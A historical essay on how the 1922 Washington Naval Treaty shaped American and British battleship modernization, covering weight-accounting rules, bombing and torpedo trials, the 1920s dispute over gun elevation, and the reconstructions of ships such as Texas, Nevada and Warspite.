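Boilers improved greatly between the 1910s and the 1930s. The American battleship *Texas* went from fourteen boilers to six in its 1920s refit, according to battleshiptexas.info's *Modernization*. HMS *Queen Elizabeth* later went from twenty-four to eight, which halved the weight, according to TracesOfWar's *British battleships of the Queen Elizabeth class (1913)*.

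How much armor that saving could buy depended on whether a navy counted only the protection it added (gross accounting) or the change in the whole ship's weight (net accounting). Suppose a navy makes these changes to one ship:

| Change | Tons |
|---|---|
| Add bulges | +1,200 |
| Add deck armor | +2,500 |
| Remove old boilers | −1,400 |
| Install new boilers | +700 |
| **Net change** | **+3,000** |

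The refit is exactly at the limit by the net method, but by the gross method the navy has added 3,700 tons of protection and is 700 tons over. To comply under the gross method, it would have to cut the deck armor to 1,800 tons, reducing its thickness from 3.8 inches to 2.7 inches over the 36,000 square feet used earlier.

Under the net method, which subtracted weight removed from weight added, each ton saved by fitting lighter machinery allowed another ton of deck armor. This gave navies a reason to replace boilers that still worked. The gross method, which counted only weight added, gave no such incentive, but it could stop a navy from adding protection to a ship even if the ship had not become heavier overall.

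The words "thus effected" favor the gross method, but there is little evidence of what navies did in practice. Papers Past's *American Navy*, a newspaper report from June 1930, says that the US Navy Department planned to add about 3,000 tons to each of eight battleships, mainly in deck armor. It does not say whether the department had subtracted the weight of anything removed.

A British statement is closer to net accounting. In February 1938 Duff Cooper, the minister responsible for the Royal Navy, told Parliament that the improvements to the *Queen Elizabeth* class had not increased the ships' weight (Hansard, 1938). These ships had gained bulges and deck armor, so this could only be true if the dockyards had removed as much weight as they added. But he was answering a question about the ships' size after the treaty had expired, so his answer does not show how Britain had applied the limit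 while it was in force.

### Trials on real ships

The General Board's 1925 report compared several bombing trials, which Time summarized:

| Target | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Iowa*, an old American battleship under radio control | 80 dummy bombs from 4,000 feet | 2 hits |
| *Agamemnon*, an old British battleship | 114 bombs from 5,000 to 12,000 feet | No hits |
| *Ostfriesland*, a captured German battleship | 69 bombs from 1,200 to 2,000 feet | 16 hits; sank on the second day |

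The bombers did well only against *Ostfriesland*, which was motionless and undefended, and they did so by flying very low. A bomb dropped from that height hits too slowly to pierce a thick deck. The trials therefore supported the Board's view that the bombers of the time could seldom hit a battleship from high enough to pierce its deck. The trials could not show how long this would remain true as aircraft and bombsights improved.

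The most useful test of underwater protection came in November 1924, when the US Navy attacked the unfinished battleship *Washington*. The ship was nearly 76 percent complete, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington (BB-47), construction canceled 1922*, and had a modern hull. The testers set off three charges in the water nearby to imitate near misses by the largest bombs, and two against the hull to imitate the largest torpedoes. They did not run pumps or repair leaks.

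The explosions flooded some of the outer compartments but did not break the inner hull. The ship never leaned more than 5 degrees, and candles on the deck stayed upright and alight. It then survived a three-day gale. The Navy finally sank it with gunfire, which took fourteen hits from 14-inch shells and two and three-quarter hours.

This was good evidence that a deep, modern system could withstand the weapons of 1924, but weaker evidence for bulges, because the *Washington*'s protection was built into the hull from the start and a refit could not give an old ship the same internal layout. The unfinished ship also had less machinery for the shock to damage than one in service, but it had no crew to control the flooding, which made the test harder. The Board's seven admirals and one Marine general had an interest in a favorable result because they were defending the battleship's place in the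 budget.

The deck test was much smaller. Two aircraft tried to drop armor-piercing shells without explosive from 4,000 feet, and only one scored a hit. The 1,440-pound shell did not pierce the deck, but according to Time's summary it might have done so from higher up, which suggested that the deck should be thicker. Dropped from 12,000 feet, the same shell would have struck with up to three times the energy.

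The Navy kept the detailed results secret. According to Time, Admiral Eberle explained to reporters that only the Americans had been able to run such a test, because no other country was scrapping so modern a ship under the treaty.

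## The Anglo-American dispute over gun elevation

From 1922 to 1930 the British and American governments disagreed about whether the treaty allowed a navy to alter its retained ships so that their main guns could point higher. Elevation limits a gun's range, and the US Navy wanted more elevation on thirteen of its eighteen capital ships. The alteration added little weight, so the 3,000-ton allowance barely restricted it.

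### How elevation affects range

In a vacuum, a shell that leaves the gun at speed *v* and angle *θ* has a range of *v*² sin 2*θ* ÷ *g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For any one gun, range is therefore proportional to sin 2*θ*. Raising the gun from 15 to 30 degrees increases sin 2*θ* from 0.5 to 0.866 and multiplies the range by 1.73. Raising it further to 45 degrees, the best angle in a vacuum, would add only another 15 percent.

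The gain is smaller in air. The table below is for an American 14-inch gun firing a 1,400-pound shell at 2,700 feet per second. Except for the vacuum ranges, the figures are interpolated from the Bureau of Ordnance's *Abridged Range Tables for U.S. Naval Guns* (1944).

| | 15 degrees | 20 degrees | 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range in a vacuum | 37,800 yards | 48,500 yards | 65,400 yards |
| Range in air | 23,100 yards | 27,600 yards | 34,500 yards |
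| Time in flight | 38 seconds | 48 seconds | 68 seconds |
| Greatest height | 5,800 feet | 9,600 feet | 19,100 feet |
| Angle at which the shell falls | 23 degrees | 31 degrees | 44 degrees |

Raising this gun from 15 to 30 degrees multiplied its real range by 1.49. At 30 degrees the shell spends almost twice as long in the air, so drag has more time to slow it. A weaker charge, which fired the same shell at 2,600 feet per second, gave ranges of about 21,800 and 32,600 yards, again a ratio of 1.49. The 21,800-yard range is closer to the figures that American officials used in the 1920s.

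Hitting a ship at the longer range was difficult because a ship at 21 knots moves about 800 yards in 68 seconds, so gunners had to aim well ahead of it. But a shell that did hit came down much more steeply, so its path through a 4-inch deck was only about 6 inches long, compared with 10 inches for a shell fired at 15 degrees. If one navy increased the elevation of its guns, its rivals had more reason to spend their allowance on deck armor.

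### Turrets and spotting aircraft

A heavy gun pivots on two short shafts, so its rear end drops as the muzzle rises. If the rear end is 10 feet behind the shafts, it sinks 2.6 feet when the gun is raised to 15 degrees and 5 feet at 30 degrees. When the gun fires, it slides backward along the line of its barrel. If it slides 4 feet, its rear end finishes 3.6 feet down at 15 degrees and 7 feet down at 30 degrees.

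To increase elevation, a dockyard therefore had to find or make more room under the guns. It might also have to enlarge the openings in the front of the turret, change the machinery that raised the guns, and alter the loading gear so that the crew could still load them. The guns and their number stayed the same.

Extra range was little use when navies designed most of these ships. Gunners corrected their aim by watching where their shells splashed, and from 120 feet up a mast the horizon is only about 26,000 yards away. Beyond that, the curve of the earth hides the target's waterline and the base of each splash. An observer in an aircraft at 3,000 feet can see about five times as far and radio corrections to the ship. The US Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics was already pressing for more elevation in 1922 for this reason, according to *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025), a briefing by the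 wargame publisher Admiralty Trilogy.

### How far the British outranged the Americans

Five American battleships could already fire about 30,000 yards. They were the newest ones, *Tennessee*, *California*, *Maryland*, *Colorado* and *West Virginia*. The guns of the other thirteen stopped at 15 degrees, while most British ships could reach 20. Estimates of the resulting gap varied:

| Source | Thirteen American ships | British ships | Gap |
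|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy official, spring 1923 | 21,000 yards | 24,000 yards | 3,000 yards |
| Navy Secretary Wilbur, January 1925 | Not given | Not given | About 1,500 yards |
| The U.S. Naval Institute's journal, 1927 | 22,000 yards | At least 24,000 yards | At least 2,000 yards |

The first estimate comes from the Hokitika Guardian's *Naval Gun Elevations* (1923), one of many New Zealand newspaper reports that covered the dispute using news from Washington and London. The second comes from the Otago Daily Times' *The American Navy* (1925), and the third from Proceedings' *Three Power Naval Conference* (1927).

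Range figures for the guns support the smaller estimates. The British 15-inch gun reached 23,700 yards at 20 degrees. The American 14-inch gun reached between 21,800 and 23,100 yards at 15 degrees, depending on the charge, which makes the gap 600 to 1,900 yards. The gap may have been wider for the four oldest American ships, which had 12-inch guns.

The Navy official justified the 3,000-yard figure by arguing that a fleet's battle range is that of its shortest-ranged ship. This makes sense if an admiral wants every ship to fire at once, but it leaves out the five American ships that could fire 30,000 yards, farther than all but one British ship. An admiral could have opened fire with those five while the rest closed in.

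The gap mattered more because the British ships were also about two knots faster. A faster fleet with longer-range guns could in theory stay at a distance where only its guns could reach the enemy. *Naval Rivalry* (Press, 1925) includes a comparison by an American wartime naval statistician, who concluded that his country's fleet could neither force a battle nor avoid one. He also put the British advantage in total weight of gunfire at about 11 percent. The newspaper itself thought that too many things affected a fleet's strength for anyone to say which of two such similar navies was stronger.

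### The false report about British guns

Edwin Denby, the Secretary of the Navy, gave Congress a much more alarming comparison. According to the Hokitika Guardian, he told the House Naval Affairs Committee that Britain had raised its guns to 30 degrees since signing the treaty. At that angle the British 15-inch gun could reach 29,000 yards, so the thirteen American ships would have had 6,000 to 7,000 yards less range. Denby was asking for money to modernize the fleet, and Congress appropriated $6.5 million for gun elevation.

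Secretary of State Hughes repeated the claim in a speech at New Haven on 29 December 1922. He said a considerable number of British ships had received bulges, higher gun elevation and new loading arrangements to match. The accusation was serious if, as the British government believed, the treaty forbade increases in gun elevation.

The claim was also untrue. The British ambassador, Sir Auckland Geddes, complained, and on 20 March 1923 Hughes publicly corrected himself, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Limitation of Navies* (1923). He said he had relied on specific information from the Navy Department. The British government had now told him categorically that it had not changed the elevation of the turret guns on any capital ship since the ship first entered service, and that it had added no deck protection since the treaty. The denial he quoted did not mention bulges, which the clause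 allowed anyway.

Navy officials said they had not tried to deceive Congress and had told the committee chairmen as soon as they learned of the mistake. That may well be true. One British ship, presumably *Hood*, had much longer-ranged guns than the rest, and somebody may have mistaken it for the start of a general program. Maximum elevation was also hard to check from outside, because a photograph shows a gun's current angle but not how much higher it could go.

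The rumor persisted after the correction, and in January 1928 the US government had to issue another denial, which officials in London hoped would settle the matter. Wairarapa Daily Times' *British Navy* (1928) reported that the rumor had resurfaced several times and had harmed relations between the two countries. Americans who still believed it would have seen the $6.5 million as a response to British cheating.

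### The British appeal and the American hesitation

When Geddes raised the false report in March 1923, he also appealed to the State Department not to change the elevation of American guns. The treaty did not enter into force until the powers deposited their ratifications that August. Britain could therefore point to the agreement the Americans had signed, but it would have been harder to accuse them of breaking it.

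Newspapers disagreed about what Geddes offered in return. The Otago Daily Times reported that he assured the Americans that Britain would not raise the guns of any ship after it entered service. King Country Chronicle's *Washington Arms Treaty* (1925) reported that he assured them that Britain had not done so. The second version is more likely, because it matches the statement that Hughes quoted in his correction. If it is right, Britain was describing its past conduct and not promising to leave its guns unchanged.

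The appeal divided the American government. In April 1923 the Navy Department still insisted on the change for all thirteen ships. The State Department accepted that the treaty did not forbid it, but Hughes thought other countries would take it as a signal to do the same. Denby said the Navy would not start without the approval of Congress, which would have to decide whether to use the money it had already appropriated. Although he had done much to exaggerate the difference in range, he now described it as "greatly exaggerated," according to a report in Papers Past.

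*Gun Elevations* (1923) reported that by June, naval officials were saying they would prefer to confer with the other treaty powers first to clear up the British objections. The $6.5 million proposal came back that December. The New Zealand Times' *United States Navy* (1923) reported surprise among British sailors and disagreement among legal experts.

British ministers were slow to protest formally. In May 1923 Carlyon Bellairs, a member of Parliament and former naval officer, said that the United States and Japan had both voted large sums to increase the elevation of their guns, and he asked the government to make friendly representations to both. According to Hansard (1923), the minister replied that the government was not considering this. The minister did not confirm the claim about Japan.

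The government had changed its mind by the following summer. On 30 July 1924 Bellairs asked whether Britain had told any treaty power that it would consider the alteration a breach. The government replied that Britain had made representations to the United States and was making them to Japan (Hansard, 1924).

American officials declined to comment until they had studied the matter. Otago Daily Times' *Naval Armaments* (1924) reported that President Harding had recommended the change to Congress before his death and that Denby had called it vital to national defense. Theodore Roosevelt Jr., then Acting Secretary of the Navy, also rebutted point by point a claim that the real ratio of British, Japanese and American strength was 5 to 3 to 1. But he admitted, according to Time's *army navy 5 4 3*, that the gun range of thirteen battleships was out of date.

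### The refusal of January 1925

In December 1924 the administration said it would not discuss gun elevation with Britain until Congress had decided whether to pay for the changes, according to Press's *Gun Elevations* (1924). Before deciding, Congress wanted to know whether foreign governments had objected. Hughes answered in a letter to the House Naval Affairs Committee, and newspapers summarized the letter on 8 January 1925.

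He reported that Britain considered the change a major alteration and a violation of the treaty, while Japan considered it a minor alteration and therefore legal. Hughes agreed with Japan but warned that the work might revive naval competition, which American policy was trying to end.

Curtis Wilbur, who had succeeded Denby, told the same committee that he could not recommend the program because of the administration's drive to save money. He believed that the American navy equaled the British in tonnage but admitted that its capital ships were slower and had shorter-ranged guns. Representative Fred Britten asked how the two fleets could then be equal. Wilbur replied that the treaty ratio applied to tonnage and that nobody could determine the fleets' relative strength before a battle. He added that the Americans had deliberately accepted lower speed to put the weight into armor and guns.

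President Coolidge told reporters the next day that the legal question did not matter much: "Suppose we have; suppose we haven't" (Coolidge, 1925, *Excerpts of the President's News Conference*). He thought that arms limitation depended more on public support than on the treaty. In his view, raising the guns would look like the beginning of the end of that policy, and if people stopped believing in it, the treaties would eventually fail too.

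His practical objections were weaker. He did not consider the $8 million cost large, but he argued that the work would take several years, that the ships would soon be obsolete, and that the treaty lasted ten years and was "drawing to a close." In fact, the treaty could not expire before the end of 1936, almost twelve years away. He may have been thinking of the ten-year halt on new construction, but even that had nearly seven years left. Because of the halt, the Navy could not soon replace the ships, however obsolete they became.

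The Senate then voted 45 to 22 against considering the money, according to New Zealand Times' *Gun Elevation* (1925). Senator Frederick Hale, who chaired its naval committee, explained that the Senate could not approve the work while a foreign government's protest was pending. But the administration would not discuss the protest until Congress acted, so each branch was waiting for the other.

### The Americans go ahead

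Opinion in Congress shifted within two years. In January 1927 the House Naval Affairs Committee reported that increasing the gun elevation of the thirteen ships would not conflict with the spirit of the treaty, though it left the final decision to the president. The committee argued that foreign building programs had upset the treaty ratios. The House had rejected the idea in its previous session, but according to Poverty Bay Herald's *U.S.A. Sea Power* (1927), some members who had opposed it now seemed to favor it.

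It expected *Oklahoma* and *Nevada* to reach about 34,000 yards, which is consistent with an elevation of roughly 30 degrees. It expected the older ships to reach only about 24,000 yards, a gain of perhaps 2,000 or 3,000, presumably because their turrets had less room for the change.

A conference at Geneva that summer gave the Americans another reason to increase their guns' elevation. Britain proposed keeping battleships in service for 26 years instead of 20, and Proceedings objected that the United States would then have to keep its thirteen short-ranged ships for six more years. The conference failed, mainly over cruisers, but the objection was sound, because the longer a navy had to keep a ship, the more it lost by leaving a fault uncorrected.

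The Navy then increased the gun elevation on some ships as it rebuilt them. Britain does not seem to have stopped any of this work. In 1930 A. V. Alexander, the minister responsible for the Royal Navy, told Winston Churchill that the previous government, in which Churchill had been Chancellor of the Exchequer, had apparently been unable to object effectively.

### Alexander's statement

Alexander defended the new London Naval Treaty against Churchill's attacks in the House of Commons on 15 May 1930. Hansard (1930) records Alexander saying that the conference had reached a "reasonable arrangement" about the modernization of the American fleet. He said the Americans had already modernized all their capital ships except, he thought, three. He added that they had believed the Washington treaty did not forbid the work, and that Britain now agreed they were "quite entitled to do it."

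Alexander did not mention guns. But on 5 June, when Captain Harry Crookshank asked the prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, whether the London conference had reached an agreement on the elevation of American guns, MacDonald referred him to Alexander's speech. Crookshank asked whether anyone had signed anything. MacDonald replied only that Alexander had explained it fully, according to Hansard (1930). Crookshank thought it would be better to have such things in writing. The public record of the settlement was therefore a minister's remark during a debate.

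Alexander's figure of three does not hold up well as a statement about gun elevation. The London treaty left the United States with fifteen capital ships, because *Florida*, *Utah* and *Wyoming* were to leave the battle fleet. The fifteen fall into these groups:

| Ships | Main guns in May 1930 |
|---|---|
| *Tennessee*, *California*, *Maryland*, *Colorado*, *West Virginia* | Long-ranged from the start, so they needed no change |
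| *Nevada*, *Oklahoma* | Raised when the Navy rebuilt the ships |
| *Pennsylvania*, *Arizona* | Both ships still in dockyard hands |
| *New Mexico*, *Mississippi*, *Idaho* | Not yet raised |
| *Arkansas*, *New York*, *Texas* | Doubtful |

Alexander's three ships were probably *New Mexico*, *Mississippi* and *Idaho*. The June 1930 newspaper report that eight American battleships were due for modernization fits this guess, since those three and the five newest make eight. It also shows that Alexander was wrong if he meant that the Americans had fully modernized all but three ships. His number fits better as a count of the ships whose guns still needed work.

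Even then, *Pennsylvania* and *Arizona* were still in the dockyard. *Arkansas*, *New York* and *Texas* are a bigger problem for Alexander's count, because their rebuilding seems not to have included raising the guns. The Navy began rebuilding *Texas* in 1925, the year the Senate refused the money for gun elevation, and in January 1927 the House committee was still proposing the change for all thirteen ships. Alexander probably counted any modernized ship as one with raised guns. If so, the number of American ships still waiting for the change was closer to six than three, or eight counting the two in the dockyard.

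### The British legal argument

Hughes's letter, as the newspapers summarized it, gives the British conclusion but little of the reasoning. To get from the text of the clause to that conclusion, the British needed three premises:

1. A navy may reconstruct a retained ship only to defend it against air and submarine attack.
2. Altering a ship to give its guns more elevation is reconstruction.
3. More elevation is not a defense against air or submarine attack.

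It is hard to argue that raising the guns was defensive in this sense. Although an inventive lawyer might have said that a heavy gun pointing higher could fire at aircraft, the US Navy had asked for the change so that its battleships could hit other battleships from farther away, and had said so repeatedly in public.

The claim that the treaty allowed only defensive reconstruction is weaker. The opening words of the clause support it, but the exception that let France and Italy fit larger guns suggests that the delegates relied on the list of forbidden changes to control armament. Even so, Hughes did not need to reject the claim, because he could argue that an alteration this small was not reconstruction.

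The dispute therefore came down mostly to whether the work was major or minor, and the treaty had no test for that. Judged by the work itself, the American view that it was minor is reasonable, since each ship kept the same hull, engines, armor and guns. At $6.5 million for thirteen ships, the alteration would have cost $500,000 a ship, compared with about $1.7 million a ship in Schofield's estimate for modernizing the whole fleet. But $500,000 was still a lot for a supposedly minor change, and Coolidge's figure of $8 million would raise it to more than $600,000.

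Increasing the guns' elevation was a major alteration in its effect, because it could extend a gun's range by about half. The clause did not let the United States replace a 14-inch gun with a 15-inch one, but on the American reading it did let the Navy make the 14-inch gun reach almost 11,000 yards farther. If the delegates wanted to freeze the offensive power of the old ships, they left a large gap.

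It is not clear that the delegates wanted to limit gun elevation on existing ships. Salmond explained the clause as a way to stop navies from getting new ships by rebuilding old ones, and a battleship whose guns could elevate further was still recognizably the same ship. The delegates limited the tonnage and gun caliber of new ships but not the elevation of their guns. They do not seem to have thought of elevation as something the treaty limited.

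### The American and Japanese reply

The best textual argument for the Americans is the word "general." The delegates barred changes to the "general type of mounting" of the main guns. If they had wanted to bar every change to the mounting, they could have written only "mounting." The phrase "general type" suggests that a navy could change details such as elevation, since a turret whose guns rise to 30 degrees instead of 15 is still the same general type of turret.

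A British lawyer could answer with the strict reading, under which even a change not on the list needs a defensive purpose. That answer is consistent, but it works only if the change counts as reconstruction, so it depends on how the disagreement over major and minor work is settled.

The distinction also becomes awkward when a navy makes several changes at once. Suppose a dockyard fits bulges, thickens the deck and increases the guns' elevation in one visit. The visit as a whole is plainly reconstruction, but the gun work has nothing to do with its defensive purpose. If the dockyard had done only the gun work a year earlier, Hughes and the Japanese would have called it a minor alteration. It would be strange for the legality of the gun work to depend on what else the dockyard was doing, so the reply is more convincing if it treats each change separately.

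All three governments had interests in the outcome. Britain's reading preserved its advantage over thirteen American ships, and Britain gave up nothing by it. Japan, if Bellairs was right, had already voted money for the same alteration. Hughes's opinion deserves more weight because he opposed the work and could have ended the argument by declaring it illegal. He had also presided over the conference, although from the newspaper summaries he does not appear to have claimed any special knowledge of what the delegates had intended.

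On balance, the American and Japanese reading is somewhat better, mainly because of the phrase about mountings and because the treaty sets no limit on elevation elsewhere. Britain's later agreement adds little to the legal case, because Alexander was defending a new treaty with the United States, most of the work he was talking about was under way or finished, and he had no obvious way to reverse it.

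### Whether it was wise

Hughes separated the question of whether the United States had the legal right to increase its guns' elevation from whether it should. The Navy supported the increase, arguing that British ships outranged thirteen of its own, and supporters in the Senate wanted those thirteen to have equal range. But matching the British did not require an elevation of 30 degrees. According to Bureau of Ordnance tables, the American 14-inch gun could reach 24,000 yards at 16 to 17½ degrees, depending on the charge.

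At 30 degrees the same gun would reach 32,600 to 34,500 yards. The American ships would then have outranged the British ships by about 9,000 to 11,000 yards, several times the gap the Americans were complaining about. British officials who read the House committee's forecast of 34,000 yards for *Oklahoma* and *Nevada* could reasonably have seen it as more than an attempt to catch up. Even at 30 degrees, the British 15-inch gun would have reached only 29,000 yards.

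This supports Hughes's worry about competition. An increase that one navy presented as parity would leave the other behind and give it a reason to respond. A smaller increase, to 18 degrees for instance, would have removed the American grievance without creating a British one. The newspaper reports and parliamentary answers show no sign that either government proposed such a compromise. But the dockyards would have had to open up the turrets for a small gain, and the Navy wanted to use the longer ranges that aircraft spotting had made possible.

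Coolidge's larger fear, that raising the guns would undermine the treaty itself, did not come true in his time. The Americans went ahead, and in 1930 Britain, Japan and the United States still agreed on a new treaty with deeper cuts. The delay may have helped, because by then the British and American governments were on better terms and Britain could accept the change as part of a wider bargain. Hughes had predicted that other countries would raise their guns too, and Britain and Japan did so on some of their ships in the 1930s, though both had reasons to modernize old ships whatever the Americans did.

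## American and British rebuilding, 1924 to 1939

The United States and Britain kept the most ships, so the treaty let them add the most tonnage in total. Between 1925 and 1934 the US Navy rebuilt thirteen battleships. The Royal Navy added bulges to old ships in the 1920s, then gave four of them new machinery and thicker decks between 1934 and 1941.

### The coal-burners and the quarrel over oil

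The Americans started with the six ships that still burned coal: *Florida*, *Utah*, *Wyoming*, *Arkansas*, *New York* and *Texas*. Several were in poor condition. In a 1924 letter to Congress, which Time's *Army & Navy* summarized, Theodore Roosevelt Jr. reported that *Florida* had spent 316 days in navy yards for repairs over two fiscal years, and *Arkansas* 303. *Florida* could reach only 12 knots.

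The Navy wanted to fit these ships with oil-burning boilers. The reconstruction clause did not mention fuel, but the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, told the House of Commons that the change would violate the treaty, according to Time. His government also said, in its complaint to the United States about gun elevation, that spending money to increase a capital ship's radius of action was a breach, according to Hansard.

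This was the strict reading of the clause, and Britain lost little by it. The *Queen Elizabeth* class had burned oil from the start, and Navy Secretary Wilbur told Congress in 1924 that British battleships could already steam farther than American ones. The U.S. Naval Institute's *American Naval Strength* (1924) reprinted his comparison from a British naval weekly, which expressed doubt that any effective modernization could comply with the treaty.

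In April 1924 Coolidge told reporters that Wilbur and the Secretary of State were still considering whether the treaty allowed the conversion. Either way, he was reluctant to go ahead if it would make other countries spend more. The best American argument was that the old boilers were wearing out, and a navy replacing them in 1924 was unlikely to buy coal-fired ones. That is a good case for new boilers, but the conversion would also greatly increase the ships' range, which had nothing to do with aircraft or submarines.

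The chairman of the House Naval Affairs Committee consulted the State Department and went ahead with the bill. Voteview's *68th Congress > House > Vote 113* (1924) records that the House passed it by 168 to 138 on 28 May. Senator King of Utah then blocked it until December, when the Senate passed it without a recorded vote. According to *Time*, the act provided $18 million for bulges, deck armor and oil-burning equipment on the six ships, and let the president suspend the work if the powers called another disarmament conference. *Time* described the new deck armor as protection against bombs and "plunging fire."

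A newspaper report in Papers Past put the cost at $8.36 million, but that figure is probably missing a digit, since *Texas* alone cost $3.48 million.

Congress later added $1.35 million for aircraft catapults. In *To Authorize Certain Alterations to the Six Coal-Burning Battleships* (1926), the Senate Committee on Naval Affairs explained that without a catapult, a ship had to stop and lower its aircraft into the water, and the aircraft could take off only if the sea was fairly smooth. A new catapult powered by an explosive charge could fit on top of a gun turret. *New York* and *Texas* also got new fire-control systems. A strict reader of the clause could have objected to the catapults and the fire-control systems too, since both helped the main guns, but the committee's report did not discuss this.

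### How new machinery saved weight and space

A steam warship burns fuel to heat water in its boilers, and the steam drives engines that turn the propellers. A dockyard could improve each stage:

1. **Replace coal with oil.** A ton of oil gives roughly 40 percent more heat than a ton of good coal. It also flows through pipes, so a ship can carry it in awkward spaces low in the hull, and nobody has to shovel it.
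2. **Fit fewer, better boilers.** Newer boilers heated water in many narrow tubes and made more steam for their weight.
3. **Put gears between the turbines and the propellers.** A turbine runs best at thousands of revolutions a minute, and a large propeller at a few hundred. Early turbines turned the propeller shaft directly, so neither ran at its best speed. Gears let both do so, and the ship needed less steam for the same power.
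4. **Use what this saves.** The navy could spend the weight and space on armor, fuel, anti-aircraft guns or more powerful engines.

The Navy took only the first two steps on *Texas*. It had drawings for a turbine in 1923 but kept the old piston engines. Even so, according to battleshiptexas.info, the ship's range more than doubled and it needed 140 fewer men to move coal. A 44,500-cubic-foot coal space became living quarters with 285 bunks.

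Speed was much harder to gain than range. The power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so going from 21 knots to 23 takes about 31 percent more power, since (23 ÷ 21)³ is 1.31. Bulges add drag, so the real figure would be higher. The top speed of *Texas* fell from about 21 knots to about 20.

### Nevada to New Mexico

| Ships | Authorized | Cost | Cost per ship |
|---|---|---|---|
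| Six coal-burners | 1924 and 1926 | $19.4 million | $3.2 million |
| *Oklahoma*, *Nevada* | 1927 and 1929 | $13.6 million | $6.8 million |
| *Pennsylvania*, *Arizona* | After a hearing in December 1928 | About $15 million | $7.5 million |
| *New Mexico*, *Mississippi*, *Idaho* | 1931 | $30 million | $10 million |

The total for *Pennsylvania* and *Arizona* assumes that the two ships cost the same. On that assumption, Congress authorized about $78 million for thirteen ships. Schofield had estimated $30 million for all eighteen.

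The Otago Daily Times (1927) reported the first bill for *Oklahoma* and *Nevada*, at $13.15 million. The Navy gave both ships bulges, thicker decks and new boilers, and raised the maximum elevation of their guns. It also gave *Nevada* geared turbines from the discarded battleship *North Dakota*, while *Oklahoma* kept its piston engines. Neither ship became faster than its original speed of 20.5 knots.

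*An Act To Authorize an Increase in the Limit of Cost* (U.S. Congress, 1929) raised the cost limit to $13.6 million in January 1929 and required the work to follow the treaty's limitations. It put the same condition on up to $650,000 of work on *California*. The condition did little to settle which changes were allowed, because Britain and the United States disagreed about what the limitations were.

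*Hearing Before the Committee on Naval Affairs of the House of Representatives* (1928) took up *Pennsylvania* and *Arizona* next. *Pennsylvania* spent two years in the Philadelphia Navy Yard from May 1929. According to Marine Review's *Modernizing Our Battleships Strengthens Naval Forces* (1931), the yard replaced all the boilers, added deck plating to protect against shells and bombs, and moved the secondary guns up one deck. It also removed much of the upper structure to give the anti-aircraft guns a wider field of fire. The ship had averaged 21.4 knots in its 1916 trials and could still make about 21 knots after the work.

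By the time Congress considered the *New Mexico* class, the Depression had made shipyard work popular. The Senate voted 72 to 13 in favor of the bill on 16 January 1931 (Voteview, *71st Congress > Senate > Vote 393*, 1931). A contemporary Dutch newspaper attributed the large majority simply to a wish to protect jobs (quoted in Warshipsresearch, *Modernisation of American battleships USS New Mexico, Mississippi and Idaho approved*, 2016). The bill became law on 28 February, and Congress received a request for the first $10 million the same day (President of the United States, *Modernization of battleships*, 1931). These three ships got the most thorough American rebuilding, including new geared turbines, and their speed rose from 21 knots to nearly 22.

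The money for the coal-burners looks less well spent. The treaty's replacement schedule, reproduced by ibiblio, listed all six for scrapping in 1934 and 1935. But the London Naval Treaty of 1930 removed *Florida*, *Utah* and *Wyoming* from the battle fleet, as the U.S. Naval Institute's *Three Veterans United States Navy* (1931) reported. Congress had spent almost $10 million on those three ships and got about four more years of front-line service from them.

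### British bulges in the 1920s

Britain had less to do at first. Most of the five *Royal Sovereign*-class battleships had bulges before the treaty. *Ramillies* got them during construction, others got them in 1917 and 1918, and *Royal Oak* got them in a refit from 1922 to 1924. Roosevelt wrote in his 1924 letter that ten of Britain's twenty battleships had this kind of protection or soon would, compared with five of the eighteen American ships.

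British dockyards rebuilt the five *Queen Elizabeth*-class ships one at a time, starting with *Warspite* in 1924 and ending with *Barham* in the early 1930s. They left the engines alone but joined each ship's two funnels into one, which kept smoke away from the bridge. They also added bulges, which even the strictest reading of the clause allowed.

*Renown*, the one British ship with its own exception in the treaty, received thicker side armor between 1923 and 1926. Its sister ship *Repulse* had undergone similar work before the treaty, so the exception let Britain give both ships similar armor.

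### Warspite and the other deep reconstructions

In March 1934 Portsmouth dockyard began a much more ambitious job on *Warspite*. Workers cut away most of the structure above the hull and replaced the engines and all 24 boilers with geared turbines and six boilers, which together weighed about 1,500 tons less. The navy used about 1,100 tons of the weight saved to thicken the deck armor, which was then up to 5 inches thick over the magazines.

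The new machinery produced 80,000 horsepower, up from 75,000. Under the cube rule, that adds only about half a knot, and *Warspite*'s top speed stayed at about 24 knots. But at nearly full speed it now burned about 27 tons of oil an hour instead of 41, so it could go about 50 percent farther on the same fuel. The work cost about £2.4 million, or $12 million at the exchange rate of the time, a little more than the Americans had authorized for each *New Mexico*.

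Britain repeated the treatment on three more ships:

- ***Renown*, September 1936 to September 1939.** Eight boilers replaced 42, and the new machinery saved about 2,800 tons. The ship could still make about 30 knots.
- ***Valiant*, March 1937 to November 1939.** Eight boilers replaced 24. The dockyard also replaced the old secondary guns with twenty 4.5-inch guns that could fire at both ships and aircraft.
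- ***Queen Elizabeth*, August 1937 to January 1941.** This ship received much the same work as *Valiant*, and the war had begun before the dockyard finished it.

The Admiralty, which ran the navy, also planned to rebuild *Hood*, but war broke out before the work could begin. *Barham*, *Malaya* and the *Royal Sovereigns* never got new engines.

The rebuilding of *Warspite* is hard to reconcile with what Britain had told the Americans in 1924. The dockyard raised the main guns' maximum elevation from 20 to 30 degrees and gave the ship more range, and Britain had called both kinds of change a breach of the treaty. But in 1930 Britain had dropped its objection to the American work, so it had little reason to hold its own ships to a stricter rule.

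Some of the work on *Warspite* could have been legal even under the strict reading. The deck armor was plainly permitted, and the navy could have defended the new machinery as the way to carry that armor without making the ship heavier. A lawyer could extend this argument to almost any change that saved weight, but not to the work on the guns.

### The rebuilt ships against the weight limit

The table compares each ship's standard displacement after rebuilding with its treaty rating plus 3,000 tons. The displacements are the navies' published figures from the 1930s, except those for *Renown*, *Valiant* and *Queen Elizabeth*, which are later estimates. The treaty expired on 31 December 1936.

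| Ship | Main work | Rating plus 3,000 tons | Standard displacement afterward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Texas* | 1925–26 | 30,000 | 27,000 | 3,000 under |
| *Nevada* | 1927–30 | 30,500 | 29,000 | 1,500 under |
| *Pennsylvania* | 1929–31 | 34,400 | 33,100 | 1,300 under |
| *New Mexico* | 1931–33 | 35,000 | 33,400 | 1,600 under |
| *Royal Oak* | 1922–24 and 1934–36 | 28,750 | 29,150 | 400 over |
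| *Warspite* | 1934–37, mostly before expiry | 30,500 | 30,600 | 100 over |
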